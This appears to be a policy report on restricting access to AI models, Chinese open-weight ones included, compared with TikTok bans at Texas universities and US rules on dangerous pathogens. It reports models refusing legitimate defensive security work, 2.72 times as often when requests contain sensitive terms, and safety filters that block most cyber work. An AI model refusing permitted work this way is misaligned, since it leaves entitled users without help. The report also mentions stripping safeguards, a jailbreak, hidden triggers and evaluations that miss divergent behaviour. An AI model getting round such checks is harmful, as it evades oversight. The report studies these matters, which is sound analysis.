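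On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. One of its five findings is that the models' behavior and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

The committees investigated for seven months. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and reviewed companies' internal evaluation records. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, federal agencies and academics. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge all of its evidence.

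In their foreword, the committees' chairmen rely mainly on evidence about what the models can do and how people misuse them. They cite Anthropic's and NIST's findings on GLM-5.3 and put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that Chinese models are dangerous, but it does not show that they conceal anything from testers. Evaluators found GLM-5.3's hacking ability with ordinary tests within weeks of its release.

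The chairmen make a stronger point about derived models, which can reach customers without disclosure of their origin. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 does not help a customer who doesn't know she is using a model derived from it, and adapting the model may have changed its safeguards since CAISI tested it.

The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. UK AISI's and CAISI's results support this for bounded hacking tasks, where by June GLM-5.2 was only four months behind, but not for every ability or model.

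The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include evaluating Chinese models systematically, creating an AI bill of materials, setting a standard for disclosing where models come from, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

A bill of materials would make evaluations more useful by connecting a tested model to the products that contain it. The proposed bar could work against the first recommendation, because agencies often rely on contractors for specialist testing. Congress would need to add a research exception to the bar, or the government could pay for evaluations that its contractors are not allowed to run. The evaluations should also cover several languages, stripped versions and the hosted services that employees use, so that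 they catch what ordinary evaluations miss.

### If Chinese developers stop publishing weights

Almost all of this knowledge depends on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away, and they may stop. The House report mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, and China's draft export controls could require approval for some releases. Z.ai has already delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model.

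The Kimi K3 assessment, which covered only hacking, shows what testing without a model's weights would be like. If the institutes used only public questions, to keep their private ones off a Chinese server, they would learn least about the abilities that developers' published scores overstate most.

Without the weights, nobody outside the company could examine the model's internal activity for a trigger, measure what it does without its refusals, or rerun an old test on exactly the same version. UK AISI's Model Transparency team, which studies models' inner workings, does some research that requires weights.

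The risks would also change, because criminals could not remove the safeguards from a model that they cannot download. Evaluators would need to test altered versions less and the service more, including its filters and its treatment of customers' data. Western governments would have to trust a Chinese company to police its own users and could not check that it applied the same rules to Chinese military customers.

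A full audit would be harder still. Even with the weights, an auditor lacks the training data and internal records needed to settle whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Without the weights, an auditor would depend entirely on the developer's cooperation. A Chinese company might cooperate if it wanted foreign customers, and the sealed environment that Google tested with Singapore's institute would protect both the company's weights and the evaluators' questions. Z.ai has already given chosen security partners access before a release. An American agency may have trouble joining them, since Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and has little reason to help the government that put it there.

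## What is known about the effect of access rules on research

The assessments of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi come from testers who managed to get the models, so they leave out any tests that access rules prevented. No published survey appears to count the AI researchers whom a government or developer has turned away, or those who gave up before asking. Most of the evidence on AI consists of individual cases, complaints and predictions. Two older restrictions, on TikTok at public universities and on dangerous pathogens, have a longer record.

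### Blocked security work

The best measurement for AI is of how often models refuse requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from an authorized competition in defending computer systems. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a legitimate request if it contained security-sensitive terms. They refused most often on the most critical defensive tasks, and users who said their work was authorized were refused more often than those who did not.

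The result about authorization may be partly due to the requests themselves, since people probably mention permission mostly when a request sounds dangerous. Even so, a researcher evidently can't count on getting past a refusal by explaining who she is, which supports programs that check her identity once and then relax the filters on her account. The study does not show that any research project failed, since getting past a refusal may take only a minute of rephrasing. It also came out three months before Fable 5, so it does not cover that model's filters.

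On June 14, two days after the Commerce Department's order took Fable offline, more than 100 security experts, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). They considered it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without a good reason. But they also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of the experts regularly used other models. That makes the order look pointless, but it also suggests that the shutdown did defenders limited harm because they could switch models, an option that researchers studying Fable itself did not have.

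Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, made a more specific prediction. She argued in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that any attempt to fix the reported jailbreak would weaken the model for defense. After Fable returned in July, she wrote in the firm's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it was passing coding, debugging and other defensive tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. She deserves some credit for the prediction, but she did not count the blocked tasks, and her most memorable example, a question about bee flatulence that set off the bioweapons filter, was unrelated to security.

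Anthropic's statements are better evidence that Fable blocked legitimate work, because the company had little reason to exaggerate this. At launch, one of its product heads told Axios that Fable might route some legitimate security work to another model. When the company apologized for hiding Fable's limits on AI research, it warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". None of these statements includes the share of harmless security requests that the filters stop. Anthropic has published a figure for how much its biology filter improved, so it could presumably publish one for its security filters.

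### Researchers who lost a model or never got one

The June order caused the best-documented interruption. The public lost Fable 5 for 19 days, and Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, on the day some partners regained access, OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" program, which gives chosen companies early access to the most advanced models. An independent evaluator would have had trouble working out how to join.

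UK AISI's access problems may also have continued after it missed Mythos 5.1. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month and a change for OpenAI, which had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Cases like these show that restrictions interrupt testing, but not how often. They also come disproportionately from prominent organizations, because newspapers are more likely to report that a national institute missed a test than that a doctoral student's application was rejected. The account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues collected in 2024 are among the few published cases involving individuals, and they were examples rather than a count.

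Even successful applications are hard to count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some developers, including Google DeepMind, do not usually name the outside organizations that assess their models. It also finds that outsiders' access is still at the developer's discretion and is often just ordinary API access. Anthropic publishes target waiting times for its cyber program and acknowledges that it is missing the one for Red Team Access, but it gives no average wait or refusal rate.

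### The warning about waivers

*Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, warned that the exemptions in the No Adversarial AI Act could become an "operational bottleneck" because agencies would have to submit written petitions and the government had lost many of the AI experts who could review them. The foundation thinks the restrictions could strengthen federal cybersecurity, so its warning does not come from an opponent of the bill.

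As evidence, FDD cites the federal ban on Chinese-made drones. Officials at several agencies reported that waiting for waivers from the ban had delayed research and operations. FDD does not say how long they waited or how many projects were affected.

The warning is still a prediction because Congress has not passed the bill. The bill as introduced also lets each agency head approve exceptions, so requests would pile up within agencies rather than in one central office. A bottleneck seems more likely under section 1532, which may require every request for DeepSeek to go to the Secretary of Defense. That law has been in force for about a year, but the Pentagon has not published waiting times that could confirm or refute the concern.

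FDD recommends clear timelines and streamlined procedures. A deadline would help most if the law also specified what happens when an official misses it, because otherwise a researcher whose request goes unanswered is in the same position as one who has been refused.

### Texas professors and TikTok

The closest precedent for banning a Chinese AI model at a university is the ban on TikTok. According to Times Higher Education's *US universities caught up in crackdown on TikTok*, about half of US states banned the app or took legal action against it, and in some, including Alabama, Georgia and Oklahoma, the restrictions applied to public universities.

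Texas also restricted access to TikTok, and researchers there sued. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) describes the effect on Jacqueline Vickery, who studies young people's use of social media at the University of North Texas. Nearly all her research concerned TikTok. She used university computers and networks to collect large numbers of videos with their comments and metadata. She had no computer of her own, and the state's rules appeared to bar her from using her phone because she also read her work email on it.

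Vickery suspended some projects and changed her research agenda. She also had trouble reviewing other scholars' papers, because she could not use her work computer to open the videos they cited. UNT told her it would not consider exceptions. The University of Texas at Austin would consider them, but its president, the university system's chancellor and the Governor's office all had to approve. Samuel Woolley, a journalism professor there, said he was "not able to actually do" his research because of the network block, according to Reporting Texas' *UT Bans TikTok Due to Security Concerns, But Some Professors Wary* (2023).

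These cases are detailed and named, which is more than AI researchers have produced so far. But lawyers choose the most sympathetic examples for a complaint, and nobody counted how many Texas professors stopped a project or how many carried on at home.

The coalition proposed that universities lend researchers dedicated laptops and set up a separate wireless network for them. The state's model plan had already suggested limiting any approved use of TikTok to separate networks. Texas therefore had a way to protect its data without stopping the research, but UNT did not offer it.

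### Why the researchers lost

Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in December 2023. In *Order* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Texas accepted that the coalition had alleged a concrete injury to its members' research and teaching, which was enough to let it sue UNT but not other universities. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so the order does not establish how much research Texas lost.

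The outcome depended on which legal test applied. The coalition wanted the test for restrictions on public employees' speech, which would have required Texas to justify the burden on its professors. Pitman instead treated state devices and networks as a "nonpublic forum", government property that the state has not opened to public expression. Restrictions there must be reasonable and not target a viewpoint.

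The judge found that the ban met both conditions. It applied to all state employees, responded to a concern about data security, and left professors free to use TikTok on personal devices that did not connect to state networks. A restriction can be reasonable without being the best one available, so the proposal for dedicated laptops did not make the ban unreasonable. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the coalition, complained that the court had not engaged with statements from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who considered the ban ineffective and even counterproductive.

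A court would probably take a similar view of a ban on DeepSeek's app. The argument is weaker for large open-weight models, because Pitman relied partly on professors' ability to use TikTok on their own devices, and few professors own a server that can run Kimi K3. Barring them from the university's cluster could leave them with no practical way to study the downloaded model unless they rented a server with their own money.

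The coalition did not ask to amend its complaint, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* lists the case as concluded. The Office of the Texas Governor has since widened the state's list, adding Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5.2), Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi K3), MiniMax and StepFun, among others, in January 2026.

TikTok moved its US operations to a majority-American-owned venture that same month. North Dakota then lifted its ban on the app on state devices, after the state's technology department concluded that it no longer posed an unusual threat. Texas Southmost College's list, updated in February 2026, still included TikTok. Researchers may therefore wait a long time for a ban to end, even after the original reason for it has weakened.

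### Anthrax, Ebola and the price of a paper

The United States restricts access to "select agents", a list that includes dangerous pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 require laboratories that hold these agents to register with the government, and their staff to pass a security check. At the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval.

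Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. For comparison, they used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of research funding. The last column is calculated from the other two.

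| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (restricted) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (restricted) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unrestricted) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per research paper on anthrax rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. Papers on *Klebsiella*, an unrestricted bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If costs for the restricted organisms would otherwise have risen at the same rate as for *Klebsiella*, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

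The field as a whole grew, as more researchers published more papers and more institutions worked together. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. In interviews, most scientists said their partnerships had survived, but sending samples, especially abroad, had become slower and required more paperwork.

The effect of the laws is hard to separate from the effect of funding, which grew after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The extra funding probably explains much of the growth in papers. It may also explain some of the fall in efficiency, since a laboratory may spend a sudden large grant on equipment long before it publishes any results.

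Morse adds that the study did not account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of experiments in high-security laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse is not a neutral critic, because he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but his objections are reasonable. Some agencies also added stricter programs of their own, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, which makes the effect of the laws alone even harder to isolate. The study provides good evidence that select-agent papers became more expensive, but weaker evidence that the rules caused the increase.

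Surveys that Morse reviews also suggest that the select-agent rules hindered research. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. These surveys may understate the harm because they covered people still working with the agents. At least two prominent scientists had announced that they would quit the field rather than comply.

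The early rules applied the same controls to every biological agent on the list, which made it unnecessarily hard to study the less dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, officials moved 13 agents into a top tier with extra security. Anthropic's cyber program also has tiers, but Section 1532 has none, even though DeepSeek's app and an offline copy of its weights pose quite different risks.

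### How far the comparison applies to AI

Restricting Texas universities or Pentagon contractors is more likely to move research on open-weight models elsewhere than to end it, because anyone outside the bans can copy DeepSeek's weights and run them on rented chips. Some experts, however, will not move with the research. Rules aimed at laboratories reach most pathogen researchers, because their work requires a laboratory with suitable containment. Restrictions on withheld models work more like those on pathogens, since researchers can get Mythos only from Anthropic.

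The pathogen rules and the DeepSeek bans differ less than they first appear to, because many select agents occur naturally in the United States, and a person with some training in microbiology could isolate them without using a registered laboratory. Critics of the pathogen rules argued, much as critics of the DeepSeek bans do now, that the controls mostly restrict people who were never likely to cause harm.

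Waiting for approval hinders AI researchers more than researchers who study pathogens. The anthrax bacterium will be much the same next year, so a laboratory that waits six months for approval can still run its original experiment. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, so a tester who waited six months for permission to study GLM-5.2 would be describing a model that many users had already replaced.

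A researcher could repeat the pathogen study for AI fairly easily, because Texas's ban covers its public universities but not private ones such as Rice. The researcher could count the papers in which each group ran DeepSeek's models before and after the state listed the company in early 2025, and do the same for an American open-weight model as a comparison. If public universities fell behind only on DeepSeek, the ban would be the likely reason. The count would miss projects that professors never started for other reasons, and it might take a few years to collect enough papers.

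### Findings that depended on special access

Special access has also made some research results possible. For example, CAISI has compared Chinese models with unfiltered American ones on hacking, and METR drew on unpublished examples when it criticized Anthropic's monitoring.

Project Glasswing is harder to judge. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that experts now consider repairs the main bottleneck. Other models might also have found some of these flaws. The program clearly made discovery faster, but the benefit to the public depends on how many of the flaws get fixed.

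### When access was too loose

The select-agent rules exist because of an attempt to abuse research access. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a scientific supplier. The supplier required customers to run an established laboratory, so he faxed false information on a forged letterhead and gave his home address. After the vials had shipped, he phoned to complain about the delay, and what he said about his planned experiments alarmed the staff. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prohibited him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

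Harris passed a check on his credentials but was not convincing when he talked about his experiments. Developers that vet AI researchers could have applicants discuss their planned evaluations with someone who runs evaluations, because an impostor would find it harder to describe a sensible one than to forge a letterhead.

The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. Investigators traced the spores to a federal laboratory authorized to hold them, so the danger probably came from inside the institution, where checks on outsiders would not have prevented it. Regulators later required regular assessments of staff with access to the most dangerous agents.

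Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010, according to Morse. None involved a theft, and only one of 3,412 shipments led to a confirmed loss. This is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules.

AI has no comparable record yet. There appears to be no public case of an approved researcher deliberately misusing a restricted model, although unauthorized users reportedly reached Mythos through a vendor's systems. Vetted access is only a few months old, and a developer that caught an approved researcher misusing a model might not announce it. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks this fall reportedly used a tool built on a DeepSeek model, which anyone could download without approval.
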